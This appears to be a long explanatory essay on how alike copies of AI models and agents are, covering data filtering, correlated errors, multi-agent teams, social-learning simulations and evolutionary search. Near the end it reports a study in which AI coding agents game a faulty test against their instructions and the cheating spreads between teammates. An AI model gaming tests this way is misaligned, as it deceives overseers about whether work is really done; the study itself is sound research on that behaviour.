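Tesla can't remove duplicates from all its data after collection, because it filters much of the data before storing it. In a keynote, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI team, spoke of 500 years of driving, more than Tesla could ever store. The company collects clips by using explicit triggers, by running small neural networks that look for particular scenarios, and by comparing the driving model's predictions with what happened. This last method applies the idea behind prioritised replay before a record is stored. It can miss a hazard that the model overlooked if the hazard caused no trouble, because the prediction then matches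 the outcome.

According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla's 2021 training set contained one million ten-second videos after seven rounds of collecting examples of the network's mistakes. The videos amounted to about 116 days of footage and took up 1.5 petabytes. During collection, the network made predictions without controlling the car, which NVIDIA calls "shadow mode".

A filtered dataset no longer shows how often the events in it occur. *nuReasoning* (2026) notes this about its own 20,000 clips, which were selected for difficulty from more than 100,000 candidates. To work out how often another car cuts in, an operator needs to know at least how many miles of driving the filter discarded.

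Even a very large fleet can record too few examples of a particular failure. In *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), the driver-assistance company Mobileye reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, but describes more data as "necessary, but not sufficient". One of its tools looks for recurring failures and searches the archive for similar cases. Since the archive may contain only a handful, another tool generates artificial versions with different weather, lighting and obstacles. The post announcing these tools gives no measurements of how much they help.

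### Filtered copies and diverse copies

A fleet gets some variety from its roads and drivers, but a thousand copies of a coding agent working on the same failed build may get none. Suppose there are 100 possible fixes and each copy tries one. The shared policy reinstalls the library 90% of the time, uses each of nine other familiar fixes 1.1% of the time, and tries one of the remaining 90, which are unusual, only 0.1% of the time in total. Reinstalling works 30% of the time because the download server is unreliable, while every other fix always gives the same result.

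The copies will almost certainly try all ten familiar fixes and, on average, about one unusual fix. A filter that keeps one record of each combination of fix and outcome reduces the 1,000 records to about 12. The alternative is to divide the fixes equally among the copies, so that ten copies try each one.

| | Identical copies, unfiltered | Identical copies, filtered | Copies that divide the fixes |
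|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Records kept | 1,000 | about 12 | 1,000 |
| Different fixes tried | about 11 | about 11 | 100 |
| Chance of having tried a given unusual fix | 1.1% | 1.1% | 100% |
| Typical error in the success rate of reinstalling | 1.5 points | no usable estimate | 14.5 points |

If only one of the unusual fixes repairs the build permanently, the identical copies have a 1.1% chance of finding it, with or without the filter. They would need about 270,000 runs to raise that to 95%. If a familiar fix repairs it permanently, they are almost certain to find it, and dividing the work gains nothing.

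The identical copies also measure the success rate of reinstalling about ten times as precisely, but the filter removes that information. It leaves one success and one failure, which would suggest a rate of 50%. Storing a count with each record, about 270 successes and 630 failures, restores the 30% rate and adds almost no overhead.

Keeping a count of merged logs doesn't preserve a rare log that the filter mistakes for a common one. Suppose one of the 630 failed reinstallations failed because a security certificate had expired, and its 2,000-character log differs from the others only in one digit of an error code. Changing one character affects at most three fragments, so the MinHash similarity is about 0.997. A filter with a threshold of 0.85 would merge this log with the rest and add one to the count. Checking a random 5% of the discarded logs would miss it 95% of the time. Requiring error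 codes to match exactly would save it, but only if someone knew beforehand that the code mattered.

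## How alike are copies of the same language model?

Copies of one language model differ far more in wording than in approach, and they tend to make the same mistakes. Different models also share many mistakes, though fewer. In tests on small models, two agents with different models and instructions answered questions as well as sixteen identical agents, but it is less clear that diversity was the reason. Teams of agents on large projects avoid duplicating work mainly by dividing the tasks.

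### Why random sampling changes the words more than the approach

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program that runs it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same prompt therefore soon pick different tokens, and each then continues from its own text.

Most of the choices a model makes as it writes affect only the wording. If a solution contains 50 places where two phrasings are equally likely, the model can write that same solution in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about a quadrillion. The approach depends on a few choices, and the model may be almost certain about those. If each of a thousand copies has a 90% chance of reinstalling a library, about 900 will do so, and each can explain the decision differently.

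Operators usually make sampling more random by raising the *temperature*. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If one of two options has a probability of 0.1% at a temperature of 1, its probability is about 1% at a temperature of 1.5. That makes an unusual approach ten times as likely, but the setting applies to every token. In a 1,000-token answer where each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, the expected number of mistakes rises from one to ten.

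### How similar the answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests like those people send to chatbots, such as asking for a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The study compared each pair of answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

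Answers from different models were nearly as close as answers from the same model, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Sampling at a temperature of 2 while excluding very unlikely tokens reduced the number of near-identical answers, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

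But two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Nobody has a good human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most came from language models.

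Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The models also compared time to sculptors, pickpockets, weavers and more than 30 other things, but these comparisons came largely from five models that often listed several metaphors at once. Copies of one of the other ten models might therefore produce few of the alternatives. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics the team tried.

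When the prompt told the models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of dimensions over which the pooled embeddings spread rose from about 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 34%.

### The same mistakes

When a question has a right answer, one can check directly whether copies make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, used questions whose answers one can only estimate, and measured each error in powers of ten. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and split each error into three parts:

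error = the model's overall bias + its typical deviation on this question + the chance deviation of this answer

Copies of one model share the first two parts. The chance deviations of copies in the same team were practically uncorrelated, so sampling made the answers independent in that sense. But the chance deviations were small, and typically 90.6% of the variation in a model's errors came from differences between questions, which were the same for all its copies.

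Suppose the true answer is 10 million and a model's answers scatter around 100,000. Thirty copies then give a very precise estimate of the model's typical answer but hardly help in finding the true one. With a correlation of 0.906, 30 copies have an effective sample size of 1.1, compared with 1.65 for 30 different models, whose errors had a correlation of 0.591.

Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by 1.7% in the typical case. If the errors had been just as large but scattered evenly around the truth, averaging would have removed 74 to 79%. The team also tried several remedies:

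- Changing the temperature between 0.4 and 1 changed the teams' error by about 1% at most.
- Three rounds of debate reduced the disagreement within a team by 93%, but left the shared error almost unchanged. The copies agreed more without getting closer to the truth.
- Teams that mixed five models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than those models' own teams. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made only of its best member.

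All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the error that copies of the same model had in common.

Different models also choose the same wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a test with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. If that trend has continued, today's much more accurate models share even more of their mistakes.

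The choice of model also matters more than the choice of prompt when language models act as judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel of 21 judges, which differed in model, prompt or both, to check labels for online shops. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families. By the earlier formula, any number of judges from one family would be worth at most 1.9 independent judges, while judges from different families could be worth up to 2.9. The whole panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges and was still more accurate than any single member.

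Kohli found a similar effective number of votes, between 2.0 and 2.5, across three prompts and two temperatures. His panel barely beat its best member on one dataset and did worse than it on two others. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) still found about two effective votes with 32 models.

### Two diverse agents and sixteen identical ones

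Yang and colleagues tested how much diversity helps teams of 2 to 16 agents. The agents used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1 and Mistral) and answered questions from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, logic, medicine, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. They either answered separately and took a majority vote or debated for four rounds.

The teams had four levels of diversity. At the lowest level, all agents had the same model and instructions. The other levels varied the persona (such as "expert mathematician" or "careful logician"), the model, or both. The table shows how many agents each kind of team needed to match 16 identical agents. Accuracies are averages over the seven benchmarks.

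| What differs | Voting: agents needed | Voting: accuracy with that many | Voting: best at any size | Debate: agents needed | Debate: accuracy with that many | Debate: best at any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 65.3% | 65.5% | 16 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Persona | 8 | 65.4% | 66.0% | 12 | 66.1% | 66.1% |
| Model | 4 | 67.3% | 71.5% | 4 | 66.3% | 71.3% |
| Both | 2 | 67.7% | 76.9% | 2 | 67.9% | 77.4% |

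Identical agents stopped bringing much improvement beyond about four, and diverse ones beyond about eight.

Yang and colleagues base their explanation on the number of *effective channels*, or independent sources of evidence. In their model, each new channel has a probability α of revealing any missing piece of evidence, so after *K* channels the remaining uncertainty is at most (1 − α)ᴷ of what it was at the start. If α is 0.3, four channels leave at most 24% of the uncertainty, while sixteen copies that amount to a single channel leave up to 70%. The formula assumes that the channels find each piece of evidence independently and with equal probability, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is an idealisation.

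The comparison between two agents and sixteen is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks. When two agents vote and a coin toss breaks ties, the pair is right exactly as often as its members are on average, however different they are. A voting pair can beat that average only if the tie-breaking rule favours the better member.

Another possible reason is that the pair contained stronger models. The score for identical agents averages three models of differing strength, while a pair leaves out at least one of them. The results on school mathematics suggest that the choice of models matters a lot. A single agent scored 50.8%, while two agents from the same pool of models, without separate personas, scored 86.5% by voting. Two independent agents that are each right 50.8% of the time would produce at least one correct answer only 76% of the time, so the pair's members were probably more accurate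 than the single agent.

The larger teams are better evidence, because three or more agents can outvote a mistake. The best voting team with both kinds of diversity reached 76.9%, compared with 65.5% for identical agents. But the baseline is again the average of three models, not the best one. Since none of Fortuna and Bertalanič's mixtures beat its best member, it would also be useful to compare the diverse team with 16 copies of the strongest model.

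### K*, a count of different outputs

An operator can't count effective channels directly without knowing the right answers. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate their number from the agents' outputs, using a measure they call K*. They turn each output into an embedding of length 1, arrange the cosine similarities of all pairs in a square table, and divide the table by the number of outputs. The table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, then add up to 1. They show how much of the outputs' total weight lies in each independent direction. The effective channel count is

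K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λⱼ log₂ λⱼ

For two outputs with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2.

- If the outputs are identical, *s* is 1 and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0. Then *H* is 0 and K* is 1.
- If they are unrelated, *s* is 0 and both eigenvalues are 1/2. Then *H* is 1 and K* is 2.
- If *s* is 0.7, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15, and K* is about 1.5. Schaeffer and colleagues found about this similarity between different ideas, though with another embedding model.

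Yang and colleagues report that K* rises with accuracy, but their own figures show that a higher K* need not bring a higher accuracy. These are the results for voting on ARC, a set of school science questions:

| What differs | K* | Change in K* | Accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.201 | | 81.3% | |
| Persona | 1.349 | +0.149 | 81.5% | +0.2 |
| Model | 1.245 | +0.044 | 83.8% | +2.5 |
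| Both | 1.521 | +0.321 | 87.5% | +6.1 |

Personas raised K* more than three times as much as mixing models did, but mixing models raised accuracy about twelve times as much as personas did. An operator who chose between the two changes by K* would have picked the one that improved accuracy less. In debate, personas raised K* by 0.152 but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

Yang and colleagues suggest that diversity helps among correct answers and hurts among wrong ones, so they computed K* separately for the agents that were right and those that were wrong. With personas, K* was 1.318 for the right agents and 1.222 for the wrong ones. With mixed models, it was 1.223 and 1.161. The gap is larger with personas, so this refined measure also favours them, although they are the less useful change. An operator couldn't use it in advance, because computing it requires knowing the right answers.

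This is probably because a persona changes how an answer sounds more than what the model knows. The embeddings reflect the difference in style, as they did with the startling poet, while the mistakes stay much the same. Personas did seem to help when the agents also ran on different models. Across the seven benchmarks, adding personas to teams of eight agents from the mixed pool raised voting accuracy from 72.6% to 79.6%.

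These results all concern small models that answer benchmark questions without learning from one question to the next. When agents pool their experience, diversity can help in another way, because a failed attempt with an unusual method adds to coverage even though it would lose a vote.

### Agents that divide a project

Agents writing software can duplicate one another's code as well as mistakes. In the compiler project, where 16 copies of Claude all hit the same bug in the Linux kernel, the copies also kept rewriting functions that already existed. Carlini assigned one copy to merge duplicate code and others to handle documentation, performance and the overall design. All the copies still used the same model, so only their instructions and tasks differed.

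Each copy could also run a random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample differed between copies but stayed the same for each copy, so a copy could tell whether its own changes had broken anything. Sixteen independent samples of 10% cover about 81% of the tests, whereas 16 identical ones would cover 10%.

Such a division works best when the parts don't depend on one another. Su and Wu (2026) prove in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* that when specialised agents learn separate, independent parts of a task, the amount of training data needed depends on the hardest part. If each part depends on the earlier ones, the amount depends on the combined difficulty of all the parts, which for ten equally hard parts is ten times the difficulty of one. In the compiler project, the kernel could be split into files, but some pairs of files worked separately and failed together, so Carlini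 still needed a separate search for these pairs.

A formal proof is easier to divide among agents because its many intermediate theorems have exact statements. Once a proof checker accepts one, any agent can rely on it without repeating the work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with dozens of agents taking part. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

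Two months later, 1,000 agents running an early version of a newer model reproduced the result, as Martin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. They used general-purpose tools and a shared database instead of the earlier specialised system. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model's proof took 30 hours, about a ninth of the original time. Since the number of agents, the model and the tools all changed, the comparison can't show how much work the agents duplicated.

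A search for security flaws gives a more direct measure of overlap. In the experiments behind Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, looked for flaws in 15 open-source programs and communicated through a shared forum. A separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was new and real. For comparison, the team ran agents in parallel without communication. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the study, reports results for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. The coordinated group found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, and the independent runs found 21 using about 6.5 million.

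Much of the difference came from where the agents looked. About half of the 266 flaws were outside the core directories that the independent runs had to search. Inside those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The coordinated agents chose where to look, and gradually developed their own tools and specialities.

The coordinated group and the independent runs found only 12 flaws in common. The coordinated group found more than ten times as many flaws in total, but it missed 9 of the 21 that the independent runs found. Both methods used the same model, so the way an operator organises copies can change what they find. Coordination was harder when the agents' tasks depended on one another. In that case, adding agents did not automatically help, and some groups avoided conflict by separating their work completely.

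### One agent in place of a team

If all the agents in a team use the same model, a single agent may be able to do the work of all of them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves this under certain conditions. At each step, the single agent receives the instructions and conversation history that the next team member would have received. The same model then assigns the same probability to every possible reply, so any given conversation is as likely with the single agent as with the team.

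The proof requires that tools always give the same result for the same input, that the choice of who goes next depends only on the visible history, and that sampling is deterministic or uses the same random numbers in both cases. The single agent can use less compute, because it doesn't have to process the shared history again for every role. On seven benchmarks, including coding, mathematics and travel planning, it performed about as well as the teams it imitated. It also matched one team that mixed two models, although the proof doesn't cover such teams. The team's one clear advantage is that its members can work at the same time.

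Agents may also need to find out which colleagues to rely on. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had a language model pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two colleagues, who were right 60% and 50% of the time. The model didn't know these rates, but saw the results so far before each choice. Over 30 runs, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly settled on one colleague, often the worse one, in the first few rounds and stayed with it. A standard bandit algorithm kept testing both and then mostly chose the better one.

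The proposed remedy adds a bonus for colleagues the agent is still uncertain about, like the exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning. It improved results in teams whose members differed in their model or their information. Just telling the agents to balance exploration against using what they knew often worked less well than choosing colleagues at random. Identical copies with the same information are all equally likely to be right, so an agent gains nothing on average by finding out which one to ask.

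Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DPEPO* that independent attempts by one model tend to converge on similar actions, and that no attempt can use what the others discover. Their agent instead controls up to four replicas of the same environment. At each step it chooses actions for one or more of them, sees all the results, and then decides what to try next. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal in any replica.

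The agent first learns by imitating 500 to 1,000 examples, which another language model wrote from five hand-made ones. It then trains by reinforcement learning, with a method based on GRPO. In addition to the reward for success, the agent gets a diversity score *R* for each step. The score has four equally weighted parts, which cover repeated actions and repeated transitions (the same action in the same state), each within one replica and across replicas. Every part shrinks geometrically with repetition. With a factor of 0.5, for example, a part falls from 1 to 0.5 after one repeat and to 0.25 after two.

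The score lies between 0 and 2 and determines how much of an attempt's result the step receives:

- In an attempt that does better than the group's average, the step's credit is multiplied by *R*.
- In any other attempt, the step's blame is multiplied by 2 − R.

A step with no repetition therefore gets double credit in a good attempt and no blame in a bad one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, which has text-based household tasks, and ScienceWorld, which has simulated school experiments. The table gives average success rates for a model with 7 billion parameters. RLVMR has the highest averages of the earlier methods, and its agent acts in only one environment.

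| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| RLVMR | 91.6% | 47.5% |
| Four replicas, imitation only | 95.7% | 58.9% |
| Four replicas, reinforcement learning without the diversity score | 97.5% | 60.6% |
| Full DPEPO | 98.2% | 61.4% |

Most of the gain over RLVMR was present after imitation, before any reward for diversity. The diversity score added less than one point on each benchmark. On ScienceWorld, removing either the action half or the transition half of the score alone gave worse results than removing both, so some of these differences are probably noise. The score made the agent repeat itself less, but as with the personas, more varied behaviour brought little extra success.

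Acting in several replicas of an environment at once seems more valuable than making several attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared their agent, DPEPO, with repeated attempts by GiGPO, an earlier method that acts in one environment at a time. When DPEPO had as many replicas as GiGPO had attempts, it always succeeded more often, and its token use grew much more slowly as that number rose. Compared with a single GiGPO attempt, DPEPO used about twice as many tokens per task (2,283 versus 1,115) but finished in 45 seconds instead of 71.

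The method needs environments that an operator can copy exactly. A coding agent can try four fixes in four copies of a repository, but it can't do this on a live server that has no copies.

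## What is gained and lost when the copies behave alike?

When copies behave alike, an operator can learn a lot about all of them by testing one, and users get the same service whichever copy they reach. But the population discovers less, and its members fail together. Operators don't always choose this, because copies that share what they learn tend to become more alike.

Suppose 100 copies of the coding agent try reinstalling a library and another 100 try downgrading it. If reinstalling works 60% of the time and downgrading 62%, reinstalling will still have the better record more than a third of the time. If the copies share these results and all switch to reinstalling, their next thousand runs will measure its success rate very precisely but provide no information about downgrading. They may never find out that downgrading was the better fix, because they no longer behave differently enough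 to discover the mistake.

Singla and colleagues suspected a similar effect when their six robot-hand policies all learned from one another's records and did worse. Copies of one language model start with little variety to lose. Researchers who study companies, networks and science have modelled the same process for decades and have shown when it does harm.

### A company that learns from its members

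*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) simulated an organisation of 50 people trying to learn the answers to 30 yes-or-no questions. Each person starts with the right answer, the wrong answer or no answer to each question, at random. The organisation also has a *code*, a shared set of official beliefs, which starts out empty.

In each period, a person who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's position with probability p₁. The code moves towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code's. If *k* more of these people disagree with the code than agree with it, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. With p₂ = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the probability is 87.5%.

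Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs as the code, right or wrong, and learning stops because the code can learn only from people whose beliefs differ from its own. Each person gains by adopting the code's beliefs quickly, since they are more accurate than the average member's. But the faster people adopted them, the lower the organisation's final knowledge. That knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from people who learned slowly from it.

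A mixture of fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow learners (p₁ = 0.1) ended up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners supplied most of the improvement, and the fast learners got most of the benefit before the group converged. March points out that nobody has an obvious reason to volunteer as a slow learner. An operator of software copies can avoid this problem by assigning the role.

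Replacing some members with newcomers had a similar effect. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but the code already contained what those people knew, so moderate turnover improved the code when members learned fast. Turnover mattered most in a changing world. When each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in every period, the accuracy of a group without turnover rose at first and then fell to chance. Replacing a tenth of the members each period kept accuracy at a moderate level.

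In March's model, nobody observes reality. All knowledge comes from the starting beliefs of members and newcomers, so lost variety can't be recovered. A coding agent, by contrast, runs the build and sees whether it works, so copies can discover a shared mistake if one of them does something that tests it. The model also assumes that an organisation can tell which members know more than the organisational code. Sharing still achieves a lot in the model. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which builds on March's simulation, stresses that an organised group can learn where isolated individuals cannot.

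### Copying the best neighbour

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman modelled agents that learn directly from one another while searching for a good combination of settings that affect each other. Suppose a build has two libraries, each in an old or a new version. With both old, it scores 5. Updating only one drops the score to 2, but updating both raises it to 9. A copy that starts with both old and changes one library at a time, keeping only improvements, never reaches 9 because the first update lowers the score. A copy that starts with one new library can reach 9 by updating the other.

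In Lazer and Friedman's model, fully connected groups did worse in the long run than groups in which agents saw only their nearest neighbours. In every round, each agent adopts the best solution among its neighbours if that beats its own. Otherwise it changes one setting and keeps the change if it helps. Suppose some agents have a solution that scores 2, others have one that scores 5, and nobody has yet found one that scores 9. If every agent can see every other, all the agents scoring 2 adopt the solution that scores 5, and nobody reaches 9. If each agent sees only a few others, some agents scoring 2 have no neighbour with a 5, so they experiment and may find the 9, which then spreads.

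An experiment with people gave the opposite result. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people search a two-dimensional map for 15 rounds. Each person saw the choices and payoffs of three others, and the experiment tested eight networks. Groups did better on networks that spread information faster. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reproduced both results by changing only how agents copy. The simulations had 100 agents, ran for 200 steps and were averaged over 1,000 repetitions.

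- When agents copied the best of the solutions they looked at, poorly connected networks did better, as in Lazer and Friedman's model.
- When agents copied the most common of those solutions, well-connected networks did better, as in the experiment with people.

In both cases, an agent adopted a solution only if it was better than the agent's own. The most common solution often wasn't, and the agent then went back to experimenting. On complex problems, copying the most common solution among three neighbours gave better final results in every network than copying the best one. On problems with a single peak, every method eventually found the peak, and copying the best solution was fastest.

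It also matters what the members share. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) gave 16-person groups a complex problem to solve. People in densely linked clusters gathered more diverse information but came up with less diverse theories. *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (2026) similarly finds that, in simulated teams, sparse links suit tasks that need varied search and dense links suit tasks that need members to combine information. These results suggest that copies with a common store should share raw records more freely than conclusions.

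### Giving up too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled scientists who choose between two methods, one that succeeds 50% of the time and one that succeeds 50.1% of the time, without knowing which is better. In each round, every scientist makes 1,000 attempts with the method they currently think is better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of linked colleagues. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes Zollman's models and tests how far the results extend.

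In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between two methods, and the better one succeeds in fewer than half of a batch of 1,000 attempts about 46% of the time. If everyone sees the same few unlucky batches, everyone may abandon the better method for good, because a method that nobody uses produces no new evidence. If the scientists form a ring and each sees the results of only two colleagues, some are more likely to persist long enough for better results to appear. Rings took longer to agree than fully connected groups but more often agreed on the better method.

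Zollman's historical example is the peptic ulcer. In 1954, a large study found no bacteria in biopsies from over 1,000 patients, using a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. For about two decades, most researchers set aside the correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers, each reacting sensibly to a careful study.

Diversity also has to end eventually for the group to benefit from what it finds. Zollman showed that scientists with very firm initial beliefs could safely share everything, because unlucky results didn't sway them so quickly. But when these scientists were also poorly connected, they often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) likewise warn that keeping people on different ideas can delay agreement on a successful theory.

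Rosenstock and colleagues found that restricting communication helped only when the problem was hard, the group small and the data scarce. With six scientists, the ring's advantage was about 2 percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time. The advantage vanished at 53%, where a batch of 1,000 attempts is misleading only about 3% of the time. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, fully connected groups chose correctly in 99.12% of runs and rings in all of them. Fully connected groups took 20 rounds on average, and rings took 1,977.

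They conclude that some other remedy is always better than cutting links, such as more people, more data, or scientists who sometimes test the method that looks worse. In a related model in which agents occasionally try the other option at random, full sharing worked best once they did this often enough.

The calculation with 100 scientists assumes that their results are independent, so it does not show that a thousand copies that share everything are safe from this error. A thousand copies whose results are slightly correlated may provide only as much evidence as about 20 independent ones, which puts them much closer to the small groups in which a shared run of bad luck can end the search.

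### Groups of language-model agents

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated the Mason and Watts experiment with 16 copies of the language model gpt-oss-120b. On the hardest maps, only about 5% of the 10,201 cells scored at least 80 out of 100. Without instructions about the first move, the copies tended to start at the centre. The chance that at least one copy finds a cell scoring 80 or more is about 5% if all 16 choose the same cell, compared with 56% if they choose independently at random.

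Adding one sentence that told the copies to choose their first cell at random raised the group's earnings by more than three times the estimated difference between the eight networks. Faster networks helped the randomised copies but made no significant difference to the others, because fast links are of little use when all the copies have the same information to share. Simple optimisation algorithms with the same information earned more than either version, so even the randomised copies were not searching particularly well.

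Conversation can also make agents converge even when an operator has given them different roles. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals on 20 topics. They measured the effective number of distinct proposals with a calculation much like K*. This number rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3 as the groups grew from three agents to seven. Teams of experts from different fields scored 4.7 and teams of junior researchers working as equals scored 8.1, although the expert teams' proposals received somewhat higher marks for quality. The agents were only playing these roles, so the result concerns prompts and not real expertise.

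A group can converge on bad behaviour too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so no correct solution could pass it. The instructions told agents not to write code to fit particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' submissions, which an automated check marked as accepted if they passed the visible tests. Among these agents, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

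Those records came from live teammates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Later experiments planted the record and changed one feature at a time. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in another and from 17% to 58% in a third. The 44% baseline was high because the instructions included a statement that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which alone led many agents to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

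In the first experiment, the agents that cheated adopted the same strategy but each wrote its own code, so a filter for near-identical records might have missed the convergence. Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated anyway.

Vaid also placed 256 agents in networks where each saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Three rounds after its cheat first appeared, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent, and 12% if they posted warnings. Warnings worked much less well once the check had accepted a cheat. In small teams, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat was marked as accepted, and 20% if it had no label.

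The habit depended mainly on what the agents had in their context. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting new copies without the old context thus worked somewhat like turnover in March's organisation.

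*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI agents, reports that networks of language models that exchange opinions tend to converge on the accurate answer. It also reports that moderately sparse networks do best, because in very dense ones every error reaches every member.

### Islands that rarely exchange results

Evolutionary program search can get some of the benefits of both separation and sharing. A language model repeatedly modifies existing programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and good ones become starting points for further changes. If the search always started from the best program so far, it would soon produce minor variations on one idea. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to divide the programs into populations called *islands* that evolve on their own and occasionally exchange members.

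The system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 programs on five islands by default. Every 25 iterations, the best programs move to neighbouring islands. If the islands form a ring, an outstanding program needs two exchanges to reach all of them. The islands therefore have a limited time to develop alternatives before the strongest programs arrive from elsewhere. This is the kind of temporary diversity that helped Zollman's scientists.

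Designs differ in how they limit copying. *RankEvolve* (2026) doesn't let a program migrate twice, which prevents duplicates from building up. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), a single agent runs each island, occasionally sees the best programs from neighbouring islands, and decides whether to use them. That leaves more room for independent judgement, but agents that run on the same model may all make the same choice. Islands also don't guarantee good results, and *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) argues that no single search design is best for every problem.

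The same idea could apply to copies that share notes. An operator could divide a thousand copies into ten groups, let each group pool its experience freely, and merge the pools once a week. A false belief or an accepted cheat would then stay in one group for up to a week, but so would a useful discovery.

### What an operator gains from uniformity

If all the copies follow one policy, an operator can test them as one. If the policy passes 3,000 independent tests in a row, the operator can be fairly confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time, because a policy that failed 0.1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. The result applies to every copy in situations like the ones tested. If the copies follow 100 different policies, reaching the same confidence in each policy takes 300,000 tests.

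Testing a random sample of the mixed population takes less work but gives weaker assurance. If 99 of the 100 policies never fail and one fails 5% of the time, the average failure rate is only 0.05%, and 3,000 tests spread at random over the population would find no failure 22% of the time. Users of the bad copy would still have one failure in 20 requests.

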